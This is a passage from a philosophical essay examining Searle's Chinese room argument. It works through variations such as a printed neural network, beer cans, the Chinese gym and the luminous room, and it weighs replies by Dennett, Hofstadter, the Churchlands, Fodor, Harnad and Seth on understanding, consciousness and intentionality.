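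The last candidate is a trained neural network like those behind today's conversational programs. Its book would consist mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, with fairly short instructions for multiplying and adding them. At 500 numbers to a page and 500 pages to a volume, a network with 70 billion parameters would fill 280,000 volumes, which is a large but possible library.

The program produces text one token at a time, a token being a short unit such as a Chinese character or a word. For each token it uses each parameter roughly once, in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10¹¹, operations. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so an operator who did one operation a second and never slept would need

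1.4 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 4,400 years

for a single token. A reply of twenty tokens would take almost 90,000 years. Whether such slowness should affect anyone's verdict is a separate matter, but the calculation also shows how different the work is from the work Searle describes. The characters come in and go out as code numbers, and everything in between is arithmetic. The operator never puts a squiggle next to a squoggle.

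The operator wouldn't learn any Chinese from billions of multiplications either. But with the first two books, it was easy to conclude that the whole room understood nothing, because the programmers had written the answers or the program could only discuss restaurants. Neither is true of this program. Someone may still hold that the room contains no understanding, but they need a reason that doesn't depend on picturing a phrase book.

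### "Any formal program you like"

Searle deliberately left the program unspecified. In 1984 he insisted that his refutation didn't depend on how complex or large the program was, how fast it ran, or whether it did one thing at a time or many at once. Every program consists of formal rules, so on his view a critic who asks which program is in the book has missed the point.

An author can leave out a detail for the sake of generality if nothing in the reasoning depends on it. Mathematicians do this all the time. A proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees doesn't specify the lengths of the sides, and it covers every triangle because each step holds whatever those lengths are. But a student may draw a triangle with equal sides and rely on their being equal without noticing, and then the proof covers only triangles of that kind.

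By this standard Searle can leave the program unspecified when he says that the operator doesn't understand Chinese. Whatever the program is, the operator recognises the symbols by shape and nobody tells him what they mean. Searle can also exclude a book Levesque describes, which tells the operator to translate each question into English, think of an answer and translate it back, using a long manual of vocabulary and grammar. Anyone who memorised the book would learn Chinese, but it relies on what the operator's English words mean, so it isn't formal in Searle's sense. For the list, the scripts, the pipes and the network, the operator's ignorance follows from what Searle does specify. Damper's charge fails against this part of the verdict, except perhaps in the memorised version.

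The claim that nothing else in the room understands Chinese, by contrast, may depend on what is on the paper. Searle asks how a man together with some bits of paper could understand a language. If readers agree with him because they picture a phrase book, their agreement doesn't extend to a simulated brain. Searle can still appeal to his general premise about syntax and semantics, which applies to every book. But in 1984 he described the room as a parable to remind people of something they "knew all along", and his critics don't accept that they knew it.

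Damper wanted Searle to provide a better specification or admit that he couldn't. An engineer could now provide one by printing all of a network's parameters and instructions, leaving the operator nothing to guess. This would end some arguments in which people are imagining different rulebooks. But Wilkes's worry about relevance would remain, because people reading the printout still wouldn't know which of the 70 billion numbers, or which patterns in the arithmetic, had anything to do with understanding.

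## Changing the details of the room

The operator doesn't learn Chinese, whichever book he uses. Searle also claimed that nothing else in the room understands Chinese, and this claim became harder to accept when the book changed. The third question on the checklist is how changing other details affects it. Searle called most of these details irrelevant, so critics can vary them without first having a theory of understanding.

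In his reflections on Searle's article in *The Mind's I*, Hofstadter listed five "knobs", or details that can be changed to produce different stories about simulated minds. They are the simulation's material, how closely it copies a brain, its size, the kind of being that carries it out (which he called a demon), and the demon's speed. In the Chinese room, the material is paper, the program copies concepts and ideas instead of nerve cells, everything fits into a room, and a man does one operation every few seconds. Hofstadter thought others might find more knobs, and Dennett later added the level at which someone describes the program.

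Hofstadter also varied the point of view. Suppose the simulated Chinese speaker is a woman. If someone asks her in Chinese whether she understands, the answer is yes, but the man says no when asked in English. Searle insists on listening to the man. Hofstadter thought Searle's settings made this easy because the man is our size, speaks our language and works at our pace, while the woman might need a century to reply. He expected other settings to make her point of view easier to adopt. Neither he nor Searle surveyed readers, so their claims about what each setting makes people think are mostly reports of their own reactions.

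### Beer cans

Searle himself changed the material in April 1982, when he reviewed *The Mind's I* for The New York Review of Books. He chose thirst as his example because scientists know something about its causes. The kidneys secrete renin, which leads to the production of angiotensin, which triggers neurons in the hypothalamus. A programmer could simulate this sequence on a PDP-10, a computer of the time, and have it print "Boy, am I thirsty!" Searle then imagined running the program on millions of old beer cans connected to levers and powered by windmills. The cans bang together wherever neurons would fire, and at the end a can pops up that reads "I am thirsty." He doubted that anyone would think the apparatus was thirsty.

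Searle's beer cans work like a control in an experiment. He admitted that the electrical properties of a PDP-10 might happen to reproduce some of the brain's powers, so even if a PDP-10 were thirsty, that wouldn't prove that its program had made it thirsty. Nobody expects beer cans to have such powers. But Searle changed other things too. Windmills are slow, beer cans are funny, and thirst is a bodily need. A functionalist could say that only something with a body that needs water can be thirsty, and still think that a beer-can computer could understand a story about a hamburger.

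Functionalists think the material is irrelevant if it can run the program. Searle thinks it matters whether the material has the relevant causal powers, but in a later letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied ever holding that a computer couldn't be conscious because it was made of transistors. Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, accused him of equivocating on the phrase "causal powers (at least) equal to those of brains". If the phrase means only the power to produce a mind, it gives no reason to doubt that beer cans running the program could have one. It could also suggest some special ingredient in brain chemistry, which would give a reason for doubt, but Searle admitted that he didn't know how brains produce minds.

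Dennett challenged Searle on this in a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982. Searle had granted in conversation that a beer-can machine, if it were fast enough, could control a human body just as a brain does. Dennett asked what the brain's extra powers would do in that case, and how anyone could detect them. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull a train at the same speed while working on different principles. This shows that two systems can behave alike for different reasons. But both locomotives pull the train, so functionalists can welcome the comparison too. It supports Searle only if understanding is like burning coal, which only one of the locomotives does, rather than like pulling a train.

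### A closer copy of the brain

Schank's programs worked with whole concepts such as ordering and paying. Critics at Berkeley and MIT proposed a program that would simulate every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understood a story. They asked how anyone could say that she understood the story if the machine didn't. Searle found this brain simulator reply odd because he had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that people could learn how the mind works without knowing how the brain works. This is a fair comment on Schank's approach, but functionalists can disagree about how much detail the relevant causal roles involve.

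Searle responded by imagining a man who works the valves in a system of water pipes. If someone claimed that the man and the pipes together understood Chinese, Searle would remove the pipes and have the man simulate all the neuron firings in his imagination.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle has changed his evidence. In the original room, he did all the symbol handling himself and could appeal to his own failure to understand Chinese. The man with the valves only helps run a larger system, so readers have to rely on a general feeling that waterworks don't understand things. Searle also changed both the material and how exactly the system simulates the brain. It would be fairer to simulate the brain on an ordinary computer first, then with plumbing.

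Some philosophers give a different verdict when the program is more like a brain. Andy Clark agreed with Searle in 1991 that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but he thought Searle was wrong to extend this to networks modelled on the brain. Paul and Patricia Churchland also accepted that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they thought it used the wrong kind of computation. On views like these, exactness matters because changing it changes the program. Searle can't give that reason, because his conclusion covers all programs.

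### Demons and gymnasiums

The philosopher John Haugeland replaced the person in the room with a tiny, extremely fast demon inside a woman's brain. The woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to each other, so whenever one would have signalled to its neighbour, the demon stimulates the neighbour just as the signal would have. Her brain carries on as if it were healthy. Haugeland asked whether she still understands what she hears.

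Searle said that the woman does understand, because her neurons "still have the right causal powers" and only need the demon's help. Hofstadter thought this amounted to accepting the systems reply, since Searle now attributed understanding to the woman and ignored the demon inside her. Searle called this confused, because he was attributing her understanding to the specific powers of a human brain, while supporters of the systems reply think that a system made of anything could understand.

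Searle can consistently say that the woman understands Chinese and the room doesn't, but his verdict on the woman weakens his argument about the room. He agrees that she understands Chinese even though the demon may not, so a worker's ignorance doesn't always show that the system he works in lacks understanding. To explain why it does in the room, Searle has to say that neurons have the powers needed for understanding and that paper and ink don't. This explanation relies on his theory of the brain, which he had kept separate from his argument about programs.

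Another variation replaces the operator with a mechanical arm that matches the shapes and copies out the replies. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, observed that the original operator is a conscious agent, unlike a computer's processor, and that Searle's story makes readers see everything from the operator's side. With the arm in place, people may still doubt that the room understands Chinese, but they can no longer cite an operator who says in English that he doesn't understand it. The replacement shouldn't matter to Searle or to a functionalist, since the arm follows the same rules.

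In 1990 Searle added people to the thought experiment. To answer the Churchlands, who favoured networks, he described a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who know no Chinese and each do the job of one unit in a network. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had published a similar story in 1961, in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing calculations on binary numbers and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. Mickevich's hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

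Copeland said that the mistake of reasoning from the parts to the whole was "even more glaring" in the gym than in the room. The gym also lacks the one advantage of Searle's original story, which is that a man who runs the entire program can at least report what it is like. Nobody in the gym runs the entire program. Searle could have one man do everyone's job in turn, because a machine that does one thing at a time can compute whatever a parallel one can. But that would be the Chinese room again, so the gym would add nothing to the argument.

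The Churchlands complained that no gym would be big enough. With 10¹¹ neurons and about 10³ connections for each, a simulation with one person per connection would need

10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ people,

or about 12,000 times the present population of the Earth. Kurzweil imagined the same number of people, a hundred trillion, simulating a Chinese speaker's brain. He said that the whole system would certainly know Chinese, and that nobody could rule out its being conscious. Searle's gymnasium makes that sound silly. It is harder to know what to think about 12,000 planets.

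### Size, and a quarrel about bits of paper

In the early eighteenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until people could walk around inside it, as in a mill. He said they would find only parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. But visitors to an enlarged brain would find no explanation either, and Searle thinks that brains understand things.

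Hofstadter used the same idea against Searle. He imagined the brain of Haugeland's woman enlarged to the size of the Earth, so that the demon was as big as a man and worked at a human pace. Searle could consistently say that she still understands Chinese, though very slowly, as long as her giant neurons keep their powers. But then he would have to accept that a system can understand Chinese even if it is enormous, takes ages to answer and depends on a man who doesn't know the language. He couldn't use any of those features as a reason to deny that the room understands Chinese.

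A functionalist can ignore the size of the machine but not the size of the program, because no short program could hold an open-ended conversation. Searle and Hofstadter's 1982 quarrel was about the size of the program. Searle had ridiculed the idea that a man might not understand Chinese while "the conjunction of that person and bits of paper" did. Hofstadter replied that this offhand phrase showed how Searle's image had blinded him to the program's size, but he misquoted the phrase as "a few slips of paper". In his review, Searle called this a fabricated quotation that was "dead opposite" to what he had said, and he counted five uses of it.

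Dennett apologised for what he called an inadvertent error, but said they could correct it without changing another word, because "bits of paper" already made the program sound small. He suggested imagining "the conjunction of a person and the Library of Congress with its attendant staff" instead, which he thought sounded like a system that might have powers its parts lacked. Searle had told him in a letter that all the paper in the world would add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody claimed it would, since the claim was about the whole system. Searle replied in print that he had always meant a very large number of bits of paper, and that even a system as big as the Library of Congress had no way of attaching meaning to its symbols.

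Neither side changed its mind. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett recalled 1982 as the year he and Hofstadter exposed the "cute tricks" that make the room work. In a 2013 footnote, quoted in *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, he added that Searle's protest had helped to prove their point, and that if changing one word could enable or disable a thought experiment, readers ought to know about it.

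The footnote is unfair to Searle. He had complained that the misquotation mattered to *their* argument, because it made him look as if he didn't know how big the program would be. He never said his verdict on the room depended on the program's size. Dennett's library is a better test than his footnote. Someone who laughs at the bits of paper but hesitates over the library is responding to a detail Searle considers irrelevant. But the library's staff already understand plenty of things, so Dennett should have left them out.

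### Speed and the luminous room

A person working through a large neural network by hand would need thousands of years to produce a single token. Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* that such slowness matters because speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He imagined two machines running the same program, one a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. The slow one couldn't guide a body through the world, so he thought we might call only the fast one a mind. He meant speed relative to the surroundings, since the slow machine would manage perfectly well if everything else slowed down by the same factor.

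Dennett thought that speed might make biology indispensable. If neurons use their own molecules to process information, an electronic copy might never keep up with them. The material would then matter to a functionalist, but only because of its speed. Dennett cited an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, far more than any computer could manage in 1987. Single AI chips now reach about that rate in low-precision arithmetic, though he warned that the estimate might be much too low.

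The Churchlands drew a different lesson from slowness. According to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. In the Churchlands' "luminous room", a man waves a magnet around in the dark, sees no light and concludes that Maxwell was wrong. They gave his reasoning the same form as Searle's:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
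2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for luminance.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for light.

The conclusion is false, although premise 3 would have seemed obvious to anyone standing in that room. A hand can wave a magnet a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second. The man produces the right kind of wave, but its frequency is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁴. Pinker explicitly compared the two cases in terms of speed, saying that Searle had slowed the computations down until people no longer think of them as understanding, just as the man slows the waves down until nobody can see them.

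Searle answered that the two cases differ because scientists explained light by discovering the physical effects of electromagnetic radiation, while symbols have no hidden physical effects to discover. As symbols, they can only lead to the next step of the program. In a passage from the 1990 article quoted in notes from the MIT Open Learning Library, he says his question is about the "abstract, computational properties" of programs that can run in any substance. Those properties are already well known, so further research on them won't help.

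This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that abstract symbols have minds. But a running program is a physical process, and someone might propose that a process organised in the right way *is* understanding, much as Maxwell proposed that certain waves are light. Research could provide evidence for or against that proposal. The Churchlands' analogy shows that failing to notice something in a slow, magnified version of a process is poor evidence that the process can't produce it at full speed. It doesn't show that the proposal is true, and the Churchlands themselves didn't believe that the room understood Chinese.

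Maudlin disagreed with Dennett and argued that even extreme slowness doesn't rule out thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him with an example. If we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we don't understand our own languages.

Maudlin has the better case about understanding. An animal that takes a week to recognise a tiger isn't intelligent in any useful sense, but the Chinese room only has to answer notes. It is fast enough by Dennett's own relative standard if the people outside are prepared to wait. Dennett also concedes a lot to Searle. If the slow twin runs the same program but isn't a mind, running that program isn't sufficient for having a mind. Dennett can avoid this result by making speed part of what defines the right program, but then the program is no longer purely formal.

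Pinker doesn't need to take Dennett's side, because slowness could hide understanding from us without removing it. If people would be less sure of Searle's verdict with replies that came in seconds, their confidence depends partly on speed, which Searle and Maudlin both call irrelevant.

### The level of description

Searle describes his rules at a very low level, where one squiggle follows another. In 2013 Dennett recommended looking at the same program at higher levels. A programmer might say that one part keeps track of who ate what, while another works out why somebody would ask about it. Dennett thought that at the highest level the system's powers of comprehension "are not unimaginable", and that the systems reply no longer looks embarrassing. He concluded only that Searle hadn't shown strong AI to be impossible, not that the AI programs Searle criticized could understand.

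Computer scientists often need more than one level to describe a machine. Hofstadter's example was a Sigma-5 computer that emulates a PDP-10 so exactly that users can't tell the difference, except perhaps by its speed. An engineer who looked only at the Sigma-5's operations could easily miss the emulated PDP-10.

Changing the description, unlike turning the other knobs, changes nothing in the room. If the verdict changes with the description, people are reacting to the words. But this is a problem for Dennett as well as Searle, because "comprehension" suggests a mind as strongly as "squiggle" suggests the lack of one. Searle would say that the higher-level meanings exist only in the minds of the programmers and interpreters. A more neutral description would say that a record changes when the hamburger in the story arrives burned, and that the program checks this record when someone asks whether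 the man ate it. Both sides could accept this description and still disagree about whether the record is *about* a hamburger.

None of the six changes teaches the operator any Chinese. They mainly affect how willing people are to think that something else understands it:

| Knob | Changed story | Intuition it tends to produce | Should it matter to Searle? | Should it matter to a functionalist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
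| Material | Beer cans or water pipes run the program | Nothing understands | Only if the material has the brain's causal powers | No, if the program still runs |
| Exactness | The program copies every nerve firing | Understanding seems more likely, unless pipes do the copying | No | Yes, because it is a different program |
| Size | A brain as big as the Earth, or a program as big as a library | A huge machine seems mindless, but a huge program seems less so | No | Not the machine's size, but the program's can |
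| Worker | A demon in a brain, a mechanical arm or a crowd in a gym | The woman with the demon understands, but the crowd doesn't | No, though her brain keeps its powers | No, if the work gets done |
| Speed | Replies take seconds instead of millennia | Understanding seems more likely | No | Dennett says yes for intelligence, Maudlin no for understanding |
| Level | The program tracks a story instead of matching squiggles | Understanding seems more likely | No | No, but it may reveal organisation that matters |

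### Could the verdict be a matter of logic?

Searle could reply that none of this affects his argument. He told Dennett that he had never denied the difference between a system and its parts. His objection was that neither the system nor its parts have any way to get from syntax to semantics. In a later paper on whether the brain is a digital computer, Searle said it "follows immediately" from the formal nature of programs that a program alone can't constitute a mind. If this is a truth of logic, changing the material or the speed can't make it false.

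SIUE's *Searle*, an outline of the 1990 article, calls the premise about syntax a logical truth because the same syntactic system allows infinitely many interpretations. For example, suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If a high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes "and". But if a high voltage stands for "false", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the same gate computes "or". The pattern of voltages doesn't determine which of the two the gate is computing.

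The example shows that form alone doesn't determine meaning, but not that a physical system with that form has no meaning. The pattern of neurons firing, taken alone, also allows more than one interpretation, yet Searle thinks brains have thoughts about hamburgers because a brain is more than its pattern. A running computer is also more than its pattern, as the recipe parody illustrated, and logic doesn't settle whether its other properties could amount to understanding.

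Even if Searle is right about the logic, he still has to explain what the story is for. He called it a parable that reminds people of an obvious truth. A reminder can help someone who has confused fluent answers with understanding, but it gives no new support to that truth. Searle also used the story as more than a reminder. In the 1982 exchange, after saying that the system has syntax but no semantics, he added that "you can see this by simply imagining" the man memorising everything. If readers have to imagine the case to see that he is right, the details of what they imagine are open to question.

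Searle therefore can't defend the verdict on logical grounds and also use its obviousness to support his premise. The story is weak evidence that nothing in the room understands, because people's confidence seems to depend on details that he calls irrelevant. It is much better evidence about the operator, because at every setting of the knobs, including the brain as big as the Earth, a worker can carry out all the steps without learning what any of the symbols mean.

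In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett tried to explain why the story still persuades so many people. He argued that Searle's case depends on the operator's first-person point of view, not on the premises about syntax, and that Searle had confused the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce *consciousness* of meaning. If Dennett is right, readers look for a conscious experience of understanding Chinese, don't find one in the operator, and conclude that nobody in the room understands the language.

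## Stating the assumptions behind the verdict

If Dennett is right about why the story persuades people, readers assume that the operator would be aware of understanding Chinese if he understood it, and that nothing else in the room could understand it without the same kind of awareness. Neither assumption appears in the story, though Brendel's standard requires Searle to make such assumptions explicit. The fourth question on the checklist is whether an opponent would accept them, which here means asking whether anyone could support them without having already rejected strong AI.

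### Does the operator know that he doesn't understand?

Hauser suggested that the man in the room might understand Chinese unconsciously. Normally, when someone doesn't know Chinese, both he and anyone who questions him in it can tell. In Searle's story, these two kinds of evidence conflict, because the man answers perfectly but reports understanding nothing. Hauser argued that believing the report and ignoring the answers gives people a special authority about their own minds, which functionalists and behaviourists don't accept. The result of an experiment meant to decide between rival theories shouldn't depend on an assumption that only one side accepts.

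Some evidence suggests that a person's report can be incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Roger Sperry's experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Both hemispheres showed some comprehension of language, but usually only the left one controlled speech, so what a patient says doesn't settle what the whole brain comprehends. But some researchers think these patients have two centres of consciousness, in which case the silent hemisphere may be aware of what it understands. That would make the experiments better evidence for a second mind than for unconscious understanding.

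Searle doesn't need the operator's report to be infallible, because the operator's behaviour supports it. Suppose someone passes in a note saying, in Chinese, that the operator's drinking water is poisoned. He follows the rules, hands back a polite message of thanks and takes a drink. Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt wrote in 2002 that close observation would expose the man's lack of understanding. They didn't explain how, but passing in such a note would be one way. A functionalist can accept this evidence, since believing that water is poisoned partly means being disposed not to drink it.

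Searle can defend his verdict about the operator without assuming that people always know what they understand. But the message of thanks still needs an explanation, and the operator's ignorance doesn't provide one. Hauser's objection is stronger when Searle uses the operator's report as evidence about everything else in the room.

### What counts as evidence of understanding?

In the other minds reply, critics at Yale asked Searle how he knew that other people understood Chinese, or anything else. They said he could only go by people's behaviour, so if a computer passed the same tests, he should credit it with understanding too. Searle answered that the question was what he attributes to people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He said that computation and its output could exist without understanding, and that it was no use for his critics "to feign anesthesia".

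Good answers can be evidence of understanding without being understanding itself, just as a thermometer reading can be excellent evidence of a fever without being a fever. But Searle still has to explain why answers that are evidence of understanding in a person are not evidence of it in a machine.

Searle gave part of an explanation when he discussed animals. He said that people attribute beliefs and desires to dogs and apes because they can't otherwise make sense of the animals' behaviour, and because they can see that the animals are made of similar stuff to themselves. He thought people would assume the same about a convincing robot until they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

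Similarity to human brains can't be essential to having a mind, because Searle allows that Martians might have minds and quite different brains. His argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that explaining behaviour by a program leaves no role for understanding. In other cases, one explanation doesn't exclude another. A complete account of the neurons firing in a dog would explain why it runs to its bowl, but the dog would still want its dinner. Searle would say that the neurons produce the desire, whereas a program produces only more symbols. But strong AI is the view that running the right program does produce mental states, so he can't use this difference as a premise against it.

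Simon and Eisenstadt agreed that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. They defended the more modest thesis of "empirical strong AI", that people can build a computer that satisfies the ordinary criteria of understanding. On this view, evidence of understanding can be good even though it is never conclusive, and the Chinese room does little to weaken that evidence because it is only a possible exception.

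### Does understanding require consciousness?

Searle's 1980 story did not link understanding to experience, but he later held that a mental state can be about something only if it is at least potentially conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as writing in 1992 that the mind consists of qualia, or subjective experiences, "right down to the ground". In 2013, the philosopher Terence Horgan likewise concluded from the Chinese room that genuine intentionality requires states with a felt character of their own.

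Horgan and Tienson support this view with examples from perception. When you see a red pen on a table, you experience the red as a property of an object, and the object as located in a three-dimensional room. They argue that you couldn't separate the feel of the experience from what it is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, theories that explain intentionality, or aboutness, through consciousness have become one of the main approaches to it. Their guiding idea, as Kriegel describes it in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, is that intentionality first enters the world with a certain kind of experience, and that conscious beings can then pass it on to things without experience, such as words.

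But seeing a pen is a favourable example, and understanding a sentence may be different. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, object that if experience alone fixed what a state is about, experience and content would have to vary together, and nobody has established that they do. They doubt that experience determines even the content of perceptual beliefs, and see less reason to think it determines the content of other thoughts.

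The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7. You answer 12, but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If this happened once, people might say that you had misunderstood and been lucky. But if it happened with every question for years, and you always answered the question that had been asked, it would be much harder to say that you had never understood any of them, and the experience would begin to seem like an odd accompaniment to your understanding.

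The encyclopedia also raises an evolutionary objection. If creatures that consciously understand language behave exactly like creatures that don't, predators and mates can't tell them apart, so natural selection can't favour real understanding. This objection is weaker than it looks, because consciousness could have come with a brain mechanism that selection favoured for its effects on behaviour. The sound of the heartbeat, for example, came with hearts, which selection favoured because they pump blood.

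Even if understanding requires consciousness, Searle's verdict doesn't follow. Chalmers takes consciousness as seriously as Searle does, but he thinks a system with the right organisation would have it, whether made of neurons or silicon. Someone who agrees with him can accept the requirement and still think the room might understand Chinese. Searle has to add that running a program can't produce consciousness, and the operator can't confirm this because he can report only on his own consciousness.

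If understanding doesn't require consciousness, the absence of any experience of Chinese in the room is irrelevant to whether the room understands it. Hauser makes a similar point about pocket calculators. Even if everyone agrees that calculators have no awareness, they can conclude either that calculators don't really calculate or that calculating doesn't require awareness. The same choice arises for the room, and being more confident that the room feels nothing wouldn't help anyone decide.

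### Does meaning depend on connections with the world?

The operator handles Chinese symbols but never sees the things they stand for, such as hamburgers. Critics at Yale suggested that this isolation was the problem. In what became known as the robot reply, they proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could do something very much like seeing, walking and hammering nails. They said such a robot would understand what its symbols meant.

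Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands back move its limbs, but he doesn't know this. He concluded that neither he nor the robot has any relevant intentional states, and that the robot moves only because of its wiring and program.

The man's ignorance matters only if the meaning of a symbol depends on something inside the system that he could be expected to notice. Many philosophers of language were giving up that idea around the time Searle wrote. They held that a state gets its content from its causal connections with the things it represents. Very roughly, a system has a concept of kiwis if it has a state that the presence of kiwis causes in the right way and that it uses to represent them. Putnam's Twin Earth supports this approach, since Oscar and his double are alike inside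 but mean different things by "water".

On such a theory, a robot's symbol could refer to hamburgers even if the man inside had never heard of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers "My old friend Shakey". If someone telephoned Searle inside the robot and asked him the same question in English, he might complain about seeing the same four walls. If the robot smashed up Tokyo, nobody would hold Searle responsible. The example shows that the man's thoughts are a poor guide to what the robot's states would be about, though it doesn't prove that the robot understands anything.

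The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of computational theories of mind, accepted in 1980 that running a program isn't enough for having beliefs, but he called Searle's answer to the robot reply a fallacy. Even if a man inside the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between a symbol and the world, it doesn't follow that every kind is wrong. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were right, and he spent much of the next two decades trying to specify them. One difficulty is that if a rubber hamburger sets off the robot's symbol as reliably as a real one, a causal theory has to explain why the symbol means "hamburger" rather than "hamburger or rubber copy". Hauser, who favours such theories, concedes that none of them is well established.

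Harnad treated the matter as a problem of symbol grounding, or how symbols come to be connected with things and not only with other symbols. A program might link "kiwi" to "bird" and "flightless", but these are more symbols, and someone who knew none of them would learn nothing from the links. Harnad thought that symbols had to be grounded in abilities to sense things and act on them, and he doubted that a machine could pass the written Turing test without drawing on such abilities. By 2012, however, he was arguing that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding. For him, then, connections with the world are necessary but not sufficient, and his view also relies on the assumption about consciousness.

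Searle said that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" his point, since it adds causal relations with the world to the program. This is correct if strong AI says that the program is enough by itself. In 1991 the philosopher Tim Crane openly accepted the concession, agreeing that the room alone can't understand Chinese. He thought that meaning might begin to arise once the outside world could affect the room. Hauser denies that computationalists concede anything. He says they were always talking about running programs, so it is natural for them to consider what causes a running program's states. Searle's own later definition of strong AI mentions "the right inputs and outputs", which could also include input from a camera.

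People who reject Searle's assumption can therefore accept his verdict on the sealed room because the room has too little contact with hamburgers, though he would dislike that reason. They have no reason to extend the verdict to a robot running the same program. Even if the assumption is true, it doesn't guarantee the verdict. Some theories that place meaning entirely inside the system say that it consists of links between internal states, like those in Schank's programs, and these theories favour strong AI. Searle needs the stronger claim that meaning depends on an inner feature that programs can't provide.

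### Is a machine's intentionality only borrowed?

Some early critics pointed out that the operator's symbols are Chinese, so they mean something whether or not he knows it. Searle replied by distinguishing two kinds of intentionality. A thought about Paris has intrinsic intentionality, because it is about Paris however anyone else interprets it. The word "Paris" on a road sign has only derived intentionality, because it refers to the city only because people use it that way. In his view, the symbols in the room and the states of a computer also have only derived intentionality.

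There is a good argument for part of this. Suppose that every meaningful state got its meaning from someone's interpretation of it. The interpretation would be a meaningful state too, so it would need another interpretation, and so on without end. It seems that some states must have meaning that doesn't come from interpretation. Searle also argued that psychology needs a real difference between things with minds and things without them. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had written that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle said that if it were up to observers to decide what has a mind, they could treat people as mindless and hurricanes as having minds.

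Dennett denied that any intentionality is intrinsic. He held that we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because doing so helps us predict what they will do, and that there is no further fact about which of them have genuine beliefs. On this view a machine can easily count as having beliefs, but the view raises the question of what makes the predictor's own thoughts about anything. The philosopher Amir Horowitz suggests a position in between. He thinks the mind's intentionality can be original, meaning that it is prior to that of language, without being intrinsic. On his account, people interpret their own states from the inside and so don't notice that they are interpreting them.

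None of this shows that machines have only the borrowed kind. The philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't add and that people add by using them. His explanation was that a state has genuine content only if natural selection or learning gave it its role. A state without that history is like a counterfeit banknote that matches a real one perfectly. But a machine that acquired its states by learning might meet Dretske's condition. Searle needs a distinction that rules out genuine content in every program, however its states came about.

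Ordinary uses of computers also make the distinction less clear. In Hauser's example, a cherry farmer keeps accounts in a spreadsheet, and nobody doubts that the entry "cherry" refers to cherries. The farmer's accountant once did the same work, and his calculations were about the farm's debts and income. Hauser thinks the program has taken over the accountant's role, so its calculations are about the same things. Searle can answer that the entries refer to cherries only because the farmer uses them that way. That seems right for a spreadsheet, which would work just as well if the farmer relabelled the column "plums". It is less obviously right for a robot that uses its "cherry" state to find and pick cherries, since relabelling the state wouldn't change what the robot looks for.

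One can also believe in a very strong form of intrinsic intentionality and still reject the thought experiment. Jacquette (1990), in *Fear and loathing (and other intentional states) in Searle's chinese room*, held that intentionality is a primitive relation that can't be reduced to anything else and that biological phenomena exemplify, but he judged the room "ineffective as a counterexample". The argument about endless interpretation shows at most that something has underived meaning. Searle can't defend the verdict by adding that nothing gets such meaning by running a program, because that is the conclusion he wants to draw from the room.

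### Do brains have powers that programs lack?

Searle held that brains have causal powers that programs lack, and that mental states are both products and features of the brain. He called this view biological naturalism. He also accused strong AI of a hidden dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are separate, because it treats the mind as a program that would be the same in any material. This accusation goes too far, since a program still needs some material to run on, and being able to run on different materials doesn't make it immaterial.

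Even if scientists found that human thought depended on a particular chemical process, that wouldn't settle whether computers can think either. Hauser compares the inference that they can't with an argument that electric motors produce no horsepower because they have no cylinders. The fact that petrol engines need cylinders to produce power doesn't show that every motor does.

Biological naturalism has nevertheless gained new defenders. In 2025, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which had published Searle's article, accepted a long defence of it by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and that life need not be based on carbon. Gardels's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (2026) introduced a companion essay by Seth that had won the 2025 Berggruen prize.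 According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth says in that essay that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation".

Seth offers much more biological detail than Searle did. Engineers deliberately separate a computer's software from its hardware, so that the same program gives the same result on different machines. Seth argues that evolution made no such separation in brains. For example, nitric oxide carries signals between neurons by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so an artificial replacement would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging by-products of their own metabolism, which would make signaling part of how they stay alive.

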